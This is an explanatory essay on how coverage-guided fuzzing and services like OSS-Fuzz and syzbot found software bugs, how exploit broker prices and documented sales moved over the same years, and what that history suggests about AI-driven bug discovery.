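# Did large-scale fuzzing lower exploit prices, and does its record predict what AI bug discovery will do?

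## What did large-scale fuzzing find, and what could it not find?

From the mid-2010s onward, companies and volunteers ran automated testing programs called fuzzers on much of the world's most widely used software and found tens of thousands of bugs. Yet over the same years, the prices brokers advertised for top attack code rose. People disagree about whether that history predicts what cheap bug discovery by AI will do to those prices. The answer depends first on which bugs the fuzzers found and which they missed.

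A messaging app on a phone might display pictures by passing each incoming file to an image library, which reads the picture's width and height from the start of the file, reserves enough memory for that size and copies the pixels in. If a programmer forgot to check that the pixels fit the stated size, a malformed file makes the library write past the end of that memory, and the app may crash. A bug is any defect, whether this overrun or a caption in the wrong font. The overrun is also a vulnerability, because an attacker can choose the bytes that spill over and use them to break the security rule that a picture must not run code. An exploit is working code that does this, in this case a picture file whose spilled bytes make the app carry out the attacker's instructions.

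Even then the attacker is confined to the app's sandbox, the restrictions the operating system uses to keep an app away from the rest of the phone. Getting out takes another exploit, perhaps against the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the two together form an exploit chain. The library's flaw is a zero-day as long as the library's maker does not know about it. Once the flaw is public it becomes an n-day, which attackers can still use on every phone without the fix.

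In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that people in public debate use the single word "bug" for different things and then treat all counts as economically equal. The complaint fits fuzzing well, since a fuzzer produces a file that crashes a program. Someone still has to work out whether the crash is a vulnerability, and someone else, usually with rarer skills, would have to turn it into an exploit.

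### How a fuzzer finds a bug

Fuzzers work best on code like the image library. A tester first writes a harness, a small program that passes a block of bytes to the library's picture-reading function, and supplies a seed, which can be any ordinary picture. The fuzzer mutates a copy of the seed by flipping a few bits, overwriting a number with a huge one, deleting a stretch or splicing in part of another file. It then runs the library on the mutated file and records which parts of the code ran. Most mutated files reach no new code, so the fuzzer discards them, but it keeps those that do as seeds for later mutations. This feedback makes the method coverage-guided.

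When a run crashes, the fuzzer saves the input. One defect can crash the library thousands of times in a night through slightly different files, so the last step is deduplication. Software groups the crashes, commonly by where in the code the program stopped, and the developer gets one report per group.

The feedback greatly reduces the number of runs a fuzzer needs. Suppose the library accepts a file only if it starts with a particular four-byte marker, and checks the marker one byte at a time, stopping at the first mismatch. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing has to search 256⁴ combinations, about 4.3 billion. With feedback, a correct first byte makes the program run the second comparison, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and has only the next byte to find. Trying every value in turn takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 runs. Real fuzzers need more because they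 can't tell which byte to change. A fuzzer that alters one random byte of a 1,000-byte file each time needs about 256,000 runs per correct byte and about a million for the marker, still about four thousand times fewer than blind guessing.

The saving disappears if the library compares all four bytes in a single instruction. A file with three correct bytes then produces the same coverage as a file with none, so without help such as a list of known markers, the fuzzer has to guess all four bytes at once.

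### The tools and their totals

Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, announced American fuzzy lop (AFL) on 7 August 2014, after it had already found several flaws in image parsers. *(kind of) new tool* (Zalewski, 2014) explains that AFL records each statement a program runs together with the one before it. This lets AFL distinguish different routes to the same line with less computation than comparing whole paths through the program, which made coverage feedback practical for everyday software with little preparation. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014), published a few months later, describes running AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file that contained only the word "hello". AFL altered the file until it produced valid JPEG images.

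libFuzzer followed in April 2015 from LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler. It tests a library from inside a single process, calling one function again and again with new data, and so saves the time that a fresh start of the program would cost on every run. The tester has only that one function to write. There is a price, which LLVM (2015) reported from its own experience: one very slow input can stall everything, and a bug in a code-formatting tool nearly killed the project's fuzzing machine.

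libFuzzer's users commonly paired it with a sanitizer. An overrun of a few bytes often lands in memory that the program is not using at that moment, and nothing visible happens. AddressSanitizer, the best known of these tools, surrounds each block of memory with forbidden zones and stops the program at the first touch. With the two together, LLVM found Heartbleed in less than a minute. Heartbleed was the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library on which much of the web relies, that let outsiders read a server's memory. The figure is impressive but flattering, since by then the testers knew which part of OpenSSL to aim at.

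Kernels have to be fuzzed differently because programs interact with them through calls. Many kernel bugs appear only after a particular sequence of calls, such as opening a connection, changing a setting, then closing the connection while another part of the program is still using it. syzkaller, a fuzzer from Google engineers, generates such sequences and uses coverage to decide which to keep. It appeared in 2015, and in 2017 a companion system named syzbot began running it continuously and mailing the results to Linux developers, according to Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024) in *Syzbot BoF*. The 2025 edition of *Syzbot BoF* gives a total of more than 13,500 bugs reported by syzbot by December 2025, but not the number that were vulnerabilities.

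Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do the same for open-source projects in general. A project supplies harnesses, and Google's machines fuzz each new version of the code. After five months the service had found 1,000 bugs, of which Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) classed 264 as potential vulnerabilities. The latest totals on OSS-Fuzz's page, from May 2025, are over 50,000 bugs and over 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects. AFL and libFuzzer have no comparable totals, because anyone could run them privately. The OSS-Fuzz totals include some of what they found, since the service runs libFuzzer and AFL++, a successor to AFL.

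Fuzzing removed less attack material than the figure of 13,000 vulnerabilities suggests. The word "potential" was used in 2017 because a dangerous type of memory error qualifies even if nobody has built an exploit. Google also noted that OSS-Fuzz often catches a mistake within hours of a programmer making it, before any user has the faulty version. Attackers could not have used those bugs as zero-days against users. Kernel bugs last longer. Nogikh (2025), in *syzbot ci*, put the median time to discovery at 51 days, with a quarter of the bugs taking 291 days or more. That is long enough for bugs to reach users, though syzbot tests the newest development code and will still have found some of them before a release.

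### What stayed out of reach

A fuzzer cannot test code that no harness calls, so a fuzzer's failure to find bugs is weak evidence that the code has none. In *syzbot dashboard*, Dmitry Vyukov (2018), who wrote syzkaller, warned kernel developers that if it found nothing in their part of the kernel, the most likely reason was that it was not testing that part at all. Before syzkaller could test that code, someone had to write a description of the calls the code accepts.

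In November 2024 Google reported a vulnerability in OpenSSL, one of the most closely examined software libraries. A harness written by a language model found the bug, which had probably been present for two decades and which no existing human-written harness could have exposed. In another project that already counted as fuzzed, new model-written harnesses raised the amount of code under test from 77 lines to 5,434.

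A fuzzer can also reach a line of code without testing it thoroughly. The line may behave correctly under one configuration and overrun its memory under another, and coverage feedback registers little or no difference between the two. Google gives the example of cJSON, a small library for reading structured text, where a different harness found a new vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness.

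Some program states are almost impossible to reach by random changes. Suppose the picture arrives inside a compressed archive with a checksum, a number computed from all the other bytes. If the fuzzer changes any byte, the checksum no longer matches, and the program rejects the file before decoding the picture. Testers can switch off the checksum for fuzzing, but they have a harder time with input that must be meaningful throughout, such as a document whose parts must refer correctly to one another.

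*More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, by Team Atlanta, the Georgia Tech-led group that won a US government contest in automated bug-finding, measured how much computing power helps with such cases. The team assembled 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects and ran Jazzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer for Java, on them. On 3 cores for 12 hours per target, Jazzer triggered 8 vulnerabilities. On 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times the computing, it again triggered 8. The larger run reached the dangerous operation in 29 cases, three more than the smaller run, but could not supply the data needed to trigger any of those three. It therefore left 25 vulnerabilities unreached and reached 21 without triggering them. Half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

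The score of 8 out of 54 should not be generalized to other software. Team Atlanta built the test set to evaluate its own competing method, planted 15 of the flaws, and used Java, a language that prevents most of the memory overruns that fuzzers are especially good at finding. These limitations affect the comparison between the two runs much less, because both were tested on the same targets.

Fuzzing can also miss logic bugs, where the program runs as written but the code permits something it shouldn't. Suppose the messaging company's server delivers any picture whose number a user requests, without checking that the picture belongs to that user. A fuzzer could request a million strangers' photographs without reporting a bug, because the server wouldn't crash.

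This limit has exceptions. Google pointed out in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz had found a logic error in OpenSSL, where a mishandled carry gave wrong results in arithmetic on large numbers. A harness can catch such an error by computing the answer a second way and stopping the program if the two results differ. Permission errors are harder to catch because someone first has to write down who may see what, in a form that a machine can check on every run, and few projects have done so.

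### What the next bug costs

Google responded to much of this by fuzzing on a larger scale, and by 2020 it had more than 25,000 machines fuzzing its own software and open-source projects. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Marcel Böhme, an academic who studies fuzzing, and Brandon Falk, a security researcher, asked what a further increase would achieve. They used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran libFuzzer four times for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz. They added 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, and ran AFL for longer on six others.

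"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" reports two scaling rules. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice the machines. Finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes "exponentially more machines", meaning that each additional bug multiplies the number of machines needed by some factor, which might be two. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, 512 machines would cut the time needed to crash 166 test runs from almost six hours to under a minute. Yet each doubling from one machine to eight added about the same number of new crashes.

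The explanation is a matter of probability. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a single random input triggers bug *i*. After *n* inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Each term stays near zero until *n* approaches 1/*pᵢ*, then climbs quickly towards one. Suppose the easiest remaining bug turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. Each doubling of *n* then yields roughly one more bug, and ten more bugs require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many machines. Real bugs need not be spaced this regularly, but the rule does require a few common bugs and a long tail of ever rarer ones. Böhme and Falk say it fails if all the remaining bugs are equally likely.

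The results for 512 machines were simulated by compressing the time scale of recorded runs. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so the cost estimates are, if anything, too low. The only direct evidence on vulnerabilities, rather than crashes or newly covered code, comes from the 25 programs with one known flaw each. Discovery also doesn't always follow a single curve. A three-month AFL run on libxml2, a library for reading XML documents, slowed and then entered a second, more productive phase.

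The rules suggest spending a little on fuzzing every program before spending heavily on any one, because a few resources are enough to find most of the vulnerabilities in a program that has never been fuzzed. After that, returns fall steeply for both attackers and defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine Google using 100 times its 25,000 machines, finding five new critical bugs in a month, and fixing them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month.

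That example assumes "the same fuzzer" throughout. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk collected, objected that the difficulty of a bug is not fixed, and that better ways of mutating inputs can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. In the formula, a new method changes the *pᵢ*, so a bug that one tool would hit once in a trillion tries may be easy for another. Code on which fuzzing has stalled can therefore still hold plenty of bugs that a different kind of search finds easily. This was apparently true of the Linux kernel, where a language-model tool described in *VEGA* (Tan, 2026) found hundreds of valid bugs within months, after nine years of fuzzing by syzbot.

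## What happened to exploit prices as bug-finding got cheaper?

In November 2015 the exploit broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an exploit chain that could take over an iPhone remotely. In 2024 a rival in Dubai, Crowdfense, offered up to $7 million for the same kind of chain, and its offer was unchanged in 2026. These are list prices, the most that a broker advertises. Leaks and court cases have revealed much lower prices for actual sales, and most sales never become public.

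### What the buyer gets

Most exploit buyers are intelligence agencies, armed forces and police, or the contractors and spyware companies that supply them. Mark Dowd, who has sold exploits to governments for more than a decade, described what governments want in *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

Suppose a researcher has a malformed picture that takes over their own phone about 70% of the time. An agency wants to send it to a stranger's phone, perhaps without knowing the model or software version, and a failed attempt may crash the app and alert the owner. Dowd said that getting from about 70% reliability to more than 95%, across many kinds of phone, takes a great deal of engineering. Buyers also pay more for attacks that leave no visible trace and for "zero-click" attacks, which don't require the victim to tap anything.

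A widely publicized flaw can be worth little to a buyer. In 2015 researchers disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, Android's media-playing library. Dowd disagreed with commentators who assumed the flaws were worth a fortune because most Android phones had them. As he recalled, one public exploit required about 2,000 messages and then worked only on some phones, and a buyer would still have needed another exploit to gain full control.

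Price comparisons also need to account for exclusivity. In March 2012, Forbes published a price list with an article that is preserved in a mailing-list post, Walton's *Shopping For Zero-Days* (2012). The prices assumed that one buyer got sole use of the exploit, that it worked on the newest version of the software, and that nobody told the software's maker about it. But Dowd said sellers have often sold the same exploit to several agencies, sometimes within one country, though buyers increasingly object. A non-exclusive price may therefore be only part of what an exploit earns.

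Buyers often pay in instalments that stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw. In 2013 Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose internal e-mails leaked in 2015, bought an exploit for Adobe's Flash player from a Russian researcher, Vitaliy Toropov, for $45,000. It paid half at once and the rest in two monthly payments. Under terms of this kind, Toropov would have lost $22,500 if Adobe had fixed the flaw in the first month. The figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices that AI research agents gathered from court records, leaks and press reports. It is useful but second-hand, and it contains some errors.

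An exploit's price depends heavily on secrecy, as a lawsuit filed in July 2026 shows. Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, accused a former contractor of passing its work on an iPhone chip flaw to a Spanish company, which then published research on the flaw. According to *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026), Magnet argued that publication had drawn Apple's attention and created a risk of a fix, which sharply reduces the tool's value to customers. Magnet has an interest in claiming a large loss, but its argument follows from how buyers pay.

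### The advertised prices

The table lists offers for a remote iPhone exploit chain over time. The first row is instead a price range that Forbes estimated by asking people in the trade.

| Date | Publisher of the price | Price for a remote iPhone chain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Forbes | $100,000 to $250,000 |
| November 2015 | Zerodium | up to $500,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | up to $1.5 million |
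| January 2019 | Zerodium | up to $2 million, zero-click |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | up to $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | up to $20 million, zero-click |
| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million |
| August 2025 | Operation Zero | up to $2.5 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | up to $7 million |

The Forbes, Zerodium and Operation Zero figures come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*. Crowdfense's 2019 ceiling comes from Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit broker offers millions of dollars for iOS, Android zero-day exploits*, its 2024 range from 9to5Mac, and its 2026 offer from ForkLog's *The zero-day market*.

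The exploits in the table are similar but not identical. Zerodium's 2019 price of $2 million was for a zero-click chain, which is harder to build than an attack that starts when the victim opens a web page, so some of the increase reflects a better exploit.

Google's Chrome browser is a more direct test of whether fuzzing lowers prices, because Google fuzzes its own software on a large scale. In 2012, Forbes put the price of a Chrome exploit at $80,000 to $200,000. Zerodium's 2015 list offered $80,000 for an exploit that broke into a major browser and out of its sandbox. By January 2019 Zerodium was offering $500,000 for Chrome, and in 2024 Crowdfense offered up to $3 million. The lists define the product differently, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but those differences are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

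Dellago, Simpson and Woods estimated in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022) that brokers' published prices rose about 44% a year, according to the 2026 compilation. The iPhone offers rose more slowly. At 44% a year, Zerodium's $500,000 offer from November 2015 would have grown to nearly $11 million by April 2024 and more than $20 million by the spring of 2026. Crowdfense's top offer was $7 million on both dates.

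The estimate is also limited because it relies on list prices. These are advertisements, and a broker can raise them to attract attention without buying anything at that price. The lists don't show how many exploits the brokers bought, or how far below the listed maximum they paid. The study also came out before language models became good at finding bugs, so its growth rate doesn't reflect the market's response to them.

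Most of the later rise comes from newer brokers bidding more, rather than from the same broker raising its price, which also makes prices harder to compare over time. Zerodium set its highest offer for any phone, $2.5 million for Android, in September 2019. Its top payout was still about that in the mid-2020s, according to ForkLog, and the company appears to have closed in early 2025, as SecurityWeek reported.

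Dowd objected to the phrase "up to" in Zerodium's price list. He said the maximum price describes the best possible exploit, and almost nothing a broker receives is that good. Zerodium's reported spending supports his point. In 2019 it was reportedly paying between $1 million and $3 million a month for exploits of every kind, so payments at the maximum cannot have been routine, since a single $2 million purchase would have taken most of an average month's spending.

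### What buyers are known to have paid

Jericho (2013), in *The curiously creeping value of the iOS vulnerability*, pointed out that the most expensive sales generally stay private, which makes real prices hard to track. The documented sales became public because someone talked about them, leaked them or went to court, so they are not a fair sample.

In 2007 the security researcher Charlie Miller published an account of selling a Linux exploit to a US government agency. The agency first offered $80,000 on the condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. Because offers for the same exploit varied eightfold, a single sale is weak evidence of a general market price.

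In 2012, a Bangkok broker who calls himself the Grugq arranged the best-known early sale of an iPhone exploit, from a developer to a US government contractor for $250,000, and took a 15% commission. He suspected the price was too low because "the client was too happy". The security writer Bruce Schneier at first disbelieved both the sale and the Forbes price list, but wrote in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security* that he had since been convinced. Cluley's *Zero-day exploit in Apple's iOS operating system "sold for $500,000"* repeats a 2013 New York Times report of an iOS zero-day sale at that price.

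Hacking Team's leaked e-mails are more informative because they record several purchases by one company:

| Year | What Hacking Team bought | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | $45,000 |
| 2014 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | $40,000 |
| 2014 | Windows privilege escalation, exclusive | $95,000, down from $150,000 asked |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive | $80,500, down from $100,000 listed |
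| 2015 | Flash exploit, non-exclusive | $39,000 |

Buyers could evidently bargain. The price Hacking Team paid for Flash exploits fell slightly over its three purchases, but all three exploits came from Toropov, and Hacking Team may have got a better deal as a regular customer. In November 2015 Zerodium advertised up to $80,000 for a Flash exploit with a sandbox escape, about twice what Hacking Team had paid that year. Because Toropov remained free to sell his exploits again, that gap doesn't show that Zerodium's advertised prices were inflated.

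In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into an iPhone 5C used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The seller was Azimuth Security, which Dowd had founded. The exploit got past the passcode of a phone the FBI already held, whereas Zerodium's $1.5 million offer that year was for a remote attack. The FBI's payment is the largest for a single exploit or chain in the 2026 compilation, excluding complete spyware systems. No documented sale of a remote iPhone chain comes close to the $5 million to $7 million that Crowdfense advertises.

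The most recent documented sales were of stolen exploits. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the exploit-making arm of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and in February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the broker.

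The average was $162,500 per exploit. The Justice Department described the stolen goods as exploit components, whereas Operation Zero's advertised $20 million was for a complete zero-click phone chain. The 2026 compilation is therefore wrong to compare the two prices and conclude that the broker's list price was more than 120 times what it paid.

Stolen exploits are a poor guide to market price for other reasons too. A thief cannot show an exploit to several legitimate buyers and let them bid. He can't promise exclusivity when his employer's customers may already have the same code, and he will struggle to offer years of maintenance without exposing himself. Prosecutors put the employer's loss at $35 million, a figure some accounts wrongly give as the sale price. Williams also received less than he was promised. A contract he signed in December 2023 was for $2 million, more than he received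 for all eight exploits.

### Prices that fell

Some public prices have fallen, and the clearest cases come from Zerodium. In September 2019, it cut its offer from $1.5 million to $1 million for an iPhone exploit chain that needed one click from the victim. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said that iOS exploits were flooding the market. Zerodium raised its Android offer to $2.5 million at the same time.

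In May 2020 Zerodium announced on Twitter that it would not buy any new iOS privilege escalation exploits, Safari remote code execution exploits or sandbox escapes for two to three months, because researchers had submitted so many. It also expected prices to fall for one-click iPhone exploit chains that do not survive a restart.

This is strong evidence that oversupply can lower exploit prices, even for a well-defended product. But the surplus was of working exploits, which are much scarcer than bugs, and Zerodium did not say how researchers had found the underlying flaws. The surplus also did not extend to the most expensive exploits. Zerodium kept its $2 million offer for a zero-click iPhone chain, and four years later Crowdfense was offering more than twice as much.

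The Grugq had described a similar effect in 2012 in China, where he thought prices were "very depressed" because many hackers sold only to the Chinese government. That is one broker's impression of a market he did not sell into, but it suggests that plentiful exploits and a single buyer can keep prices low for years.

Operation Zero's apparent cut from $20 million to $2.5 million would be the largest fall on record if it were a real change in price. The $20 million figure comes from a social media announcement, and no sale near that price is known. The evidence for the $2.5 million figure is thin. The 2026 compilation attributes it to an August 2025 TechCrunch article, but that article's headline is about a start-up offering $20 million for tools that can hack any smartphone, which suggests that somebody was still advertising the old top price that month.

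### The record in 2026

Crowdfense's top iPhone offer did not rise between 2024 and 2026, though it had more than doubled in the previous five years. This could mean demand has levelled off, or only that Crowdfense has not updated its price list. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, a survey of price lists as of early 2026, still used Crowdfense's 2024 programme.

The cheaper end of the trade is easier to observe because sellers advertise on criminal forums. BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, studied adverts for zero-day exploits posted there from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 32% of them were for Microsoft products and 15% for WordPress, mostly its third-party plug-ins. Exploits that run code remotely made up 34% of the adverts, and exploits that gain higher privileges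 on a machine the attacker has already broken into made up 27%. Some deals closed in under six hours.

CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reported that 77% of the advertised flaws had never received a public description. If the adverts were honest, most of these flaws stayed secret through a year of intensive AI bug-finding. Nobody independently confirmed the sellers' claims, though, so some of the flaws may not exist. The quick sales show that buyers remained, but not whether prices fell, because a cheap exploit can sell quickly too.

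In May 2026 a seller asked $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a system for running websites, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $100,000 for a Joomla exploit. The comparison is rough because one figure is a criminal's asking price and the other is the most a broker would pay, so it rules out little beyond a collapse in asking prices for this product.

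Bug bounties, which software makers pay for reports of flaws so they can fix them, are public but measure something other than exploit prices. A bounty is a fixed payment, and the hosts of Dowd's interview noted that Apple does not demand the reliability that an intelligence agency needs. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses. Apple presented the increase as a response to spyware, so it is not evidence of how AI has affected prices.

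AI did lead curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to stop paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Its maintainers were spending too much time sorting through worthless reports, many of them written by AI, so the decision doesn't show that good vulnerabilities had become cheap.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (October 2026) valued a Chrome exploit chain at $250,000. XBOW, a security company, had built the chain in six days with AI help. Google had set its top Chrome reward at the same amount in 2024, while Crowdfense's price list that year went up to $3 million. Google has fixed all three bugs in the chain, so no broker's price for it became public.

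## Why did cheap bugs not make exploits cheap?

Fuzzing made many bugs cheaper to find, yet list prices for phone and browser exploits multiplied over the same years. Three explanations fit that history, but they predict different outcomes if deeper bugs also become cheap to find.

| Explanation | Why prices did not fall | If deeper bugs become cheap to find |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing was the bottleneck | Sellers had enough bugs but too few people able to turn one into a reliable chain | Chain prices barely move until exploit-writing gets cheaper too |
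| Fuzzers found only shallow bugs | Vulnerabilities good enough for a chain stayed scarce | Prices fall if sellers reach the deeper bugs first, and rise if software makers fix them first |
| Hardening and demand hid a fall | Fuzzing lowered costs, but better defences and eager government buyers pushed prices up by more | Prices end up lower than they would otherwise have been, though perhaps still higher than today |

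### From a crash to a chain

Pesoli and colleagues argue in detail that the scarce work comes after discovery. They distinguish several products. A candidate report is a suspicion that some code is unsafe. It becomes a validated finding once the software's maintainers confirm it. A proof of impact shows what an attacker could do with the flaw. An exploit chain carries out the attack on a real target, with the reliability and stealth that a buyer expects.

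For the messaging app's image library, a fuzzer provides most of what a validated finding needs, because a picture that crashes the library is strong evidence of a bug. A proof of impact might be a picture that runs chosen code on a test phone with some defences switched off. The chain has to work on a stranger's fully updated phone, and fuzzing helps little with that.

Their cost model follows the same steps. Let *G* be what a campaign spends on generating candidates, *V* what it spends on validating them and *I* what it spends on establishing impact. Of *N* candidates, a share *s* are genuine vulnerabilities, and a share *e* of those are exploitable. One finding with a proof of impact then costs

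$$\frac{G + V + I}{N s e}$$

In a hypothetical campaign, a search produces 1,000 candidate bugs for $20,000, and checking each one costs $100. One in five is genuine, and testing each of those 200 for impact costs $2,000. If 20 of them prove exploitable, the campaign costs $520,000, or $26,000 per usable finding. Making the search free would lower that to $25,000.

The model also includes terms for preparing a fix and for the maintainers' time, because Pesoli and colleagues mainly want to know what defenders' work costs. It has no term for making an exploit reliable, hiding it or combining it with others, so the cost of an exploit chain has to be calculated separately. Suppose, again for illustration, that a chain costs $1 million to develop and that finding the bugs accounts for 30% of this. Even if finding bugs were free, the chain would still cost $700,000.

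The price may not fall by the same amount as the cost. If a government would pay $5 million and only one company can build the chain, the company can keep charging $5 million and keep the saving. If free bug discovery lets four more companies build it, they may undercut one another until the price is close to $700,000, a fall of 86%. A large exploit-writing cost therefore keeps the price high only if the people who can do that work stay rare.

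Pesoli and colleagues expect prices to diverge. Raw candidate reports would get cheaper, while defenders would pay a premium for validated findings that come with a test and a proposed fix. Production-grade chains would remain a separate product, whose price depends on exclusivity, timing and whether the buyer has an easier way in, such as a stolen password. This forecast is reasoned, but it doesn't follow from their equations, and they state that they did not model supply and demand.

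### The public stock of kernel crashes

If sellers had more bugs than they could exploit, some bugs should remain unused. Some do, and they are listed on the public website where syzbot posts the Linux kernel crashes that syzkaller finds. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) counted more than 1,500 open bugs there and 6,500 fixed ones. By April 2026 the fixed total had passed 7,000, according to *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026). Many entries include a small program that reproduces the crash. The open count is probably too high, because one defect can appear under several crash descriptions, as *SoK* (2026), a review of research on kernel bugs, describes.

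Most of these crashes look harmless, but some can be more serious than their labels suggest. syzkaller stops at the first sign of an error, which helps a developer locate the mistake but doesn't show what an attacker could do next. A report might show only that the kernel read past the end of a block of memory. If an attacker has filled the neighbouring memory with chosen data, the kernel may then treat that data as an address and write to it.

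Zou, Li and colleagues (*SyzScope*, 2021) looked for such consequences in 1,170 bugs whose reports suggested low risk. If a bug already had a fix to check against, they let the kernel keep running after the first error and varied the calls around it. They then used symbolic execution, which treats the memory an attacker controls as unknown values and works out which values would cause dangerous behavior. They rated a bug high-risk if it let an attacker write to memory improperly, redirect the kernel to other code, or make it release memory it should have kept.

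Of the 1,170 bugs graded, 183 (about 16%) were high-risk, and 52 of those were still open. Among the 287 bugs reported as illegal memory reads, 137 were high-risk, compared with 46 of the other 883. Grading each bug took at most eight hours on one processor core. So in 2021 anyone could have found dozens of dangerous, unfixed kernel bugs for the price of some computing, yet buyers were still paying for exploits.

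That suggests exploit-writing is the bottleneck, though less strongly than it first appears. A bug can be rated high-risk without anyone having written an exploit for it. Zou and colleagues did not try to bypass the kernel's defences automatically, and they built working demonstrations of a kernel hijack for only three bugs. A phone may also lack the affected code or block apps from reaching it.

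The bigger difficulty is that a broker cannot get exclusive access to a published bug. The kernel's developers might also fix it the next day, so a broker would pay little for an exploit based on it even if writing the exploit cost nothing. Sellers would therefore ignore most of the bugs on syzbot's list whichever of the three explanations was right.

Attackers did exploit at least one bug from the list. syzbot reported a flaw now known as CVE-2019-2215, and Linux developers fixed it in 52 days. Nobody realized how serious it was, so the fix took more than a year to reach Android. Google recognized the danger only after someone caught attackers using the flaw, which gives full control of most Android phones. It is unclear whether the attackers took it from syzbot or found it themselves.

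### How long the work took

A better test would compare how long professionals spend finding vulnerabilities with how long they spend exploiting them. Ablon and Bogart, of the policy institute RAND, came close to this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They obtained an exploit-making group's records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and they call the group BUSBY.

For the 159 exploits with usable dates, the median time from finding the vulnerability to having a working exploit was 22 days. BUSBY finished 71% of them within 31 days. Two took more than two years because of reliability problems.

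BUSBY had not recorded how long the searches took, so Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals in the field, who put the typical search at about a month. Ablon and Bogart then estimated the labour cost of an average exploit. A developer on $150,000 a year, with 40% added for the employer's overheads, costs about $805 per working day. Thirty calendar days of searching and 22 of writing the exploit come to roughly 37 working days, or $29,915.

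Discovery makes up about 58% of that sum, nearly twice the share in the illustration above. The true share may be higher, because the estimate ignores searches that found nothing and the 22 days include periods when work on a half-finished exploit had stopped. These figures are evidence against the claim that discovery was never a bottleneck.

However, they come mostly from easier work than building an exploit chain for a modern phone. BUSBY's records list 93 exploits for Windows and three for Android, with no separate entry for the iPhone. Phone chains need more vulnerabilities and much more engineering, so the share could be very different for them.

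The same study shows that labour only partly determines an exploit's price. Ablon and Bogart report that most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, so labour accounted for 30% to 60% of the price. They attributed most of the price to the exploit's value to the buyer and the lack of supply. If discovery had been free, it would have saved around $17,000 in wages per exploit. Any fall in price would have depended on how many new sellers free discovery attracted.

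### The bugs that fuzzers left behind

The exploit makers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed already saw fuzzers as tools for finding shallow bugs. A properly set up fuzzer could find a vulnerability within seconds, but mostly shallow ones. Reading code by hand found deeper bugs but took days, weeks or months. Ablon and Bogart also cite an experiment in which researchers planted bugs in a product and fuzzers found less than 2% of them, although planted bugs may not resemble natural ones.

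If that is right, fuzzing could have made discovery more expensive for sellers. Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities usable in an exploit, and a fuzzer can find 16 of them in a week. At first, a seller with a fuzzer needs at most a week to find one. Then the program's maker runs the same fuzzer and fixes all 16. The seller now has to find one of the remaining four by hand, which may take months, even though the fuzzer is free.

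BUSBY's records provide some evidence that most other searchers could not find its vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a vulnerability stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found it, although a quarter became public within about 18 months. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of BUSBY's stock. That figure counts only published discoveries, so rival governments or exploit makers could have found the same flaws at a higher or lower rate.

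Ablon said in a talk on the study that the low collision rate could mean either that the vulnerabilities are hard to find, so few people reach them, or that they are so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, discovery isn't scarce, and a seller who loses one vulnerability can soon find another. The study's records also can't show much of fuzzing's effect, because they end in March 2016, before OSS-Fuzz or syzbot started.

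In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Ondrej Vlcek uses broker prices to argue that an exploitable flaw is worth millions while few people know of it and almost nothing once everybody does. A flaw that any fuzzer or public AI model will find is therefore worthless to a broker. Brokers pay for flaws that others can't find, and since top prices have kept rising, to as much as $9 million by his figures, the ability to find such flaws must still be scarce.

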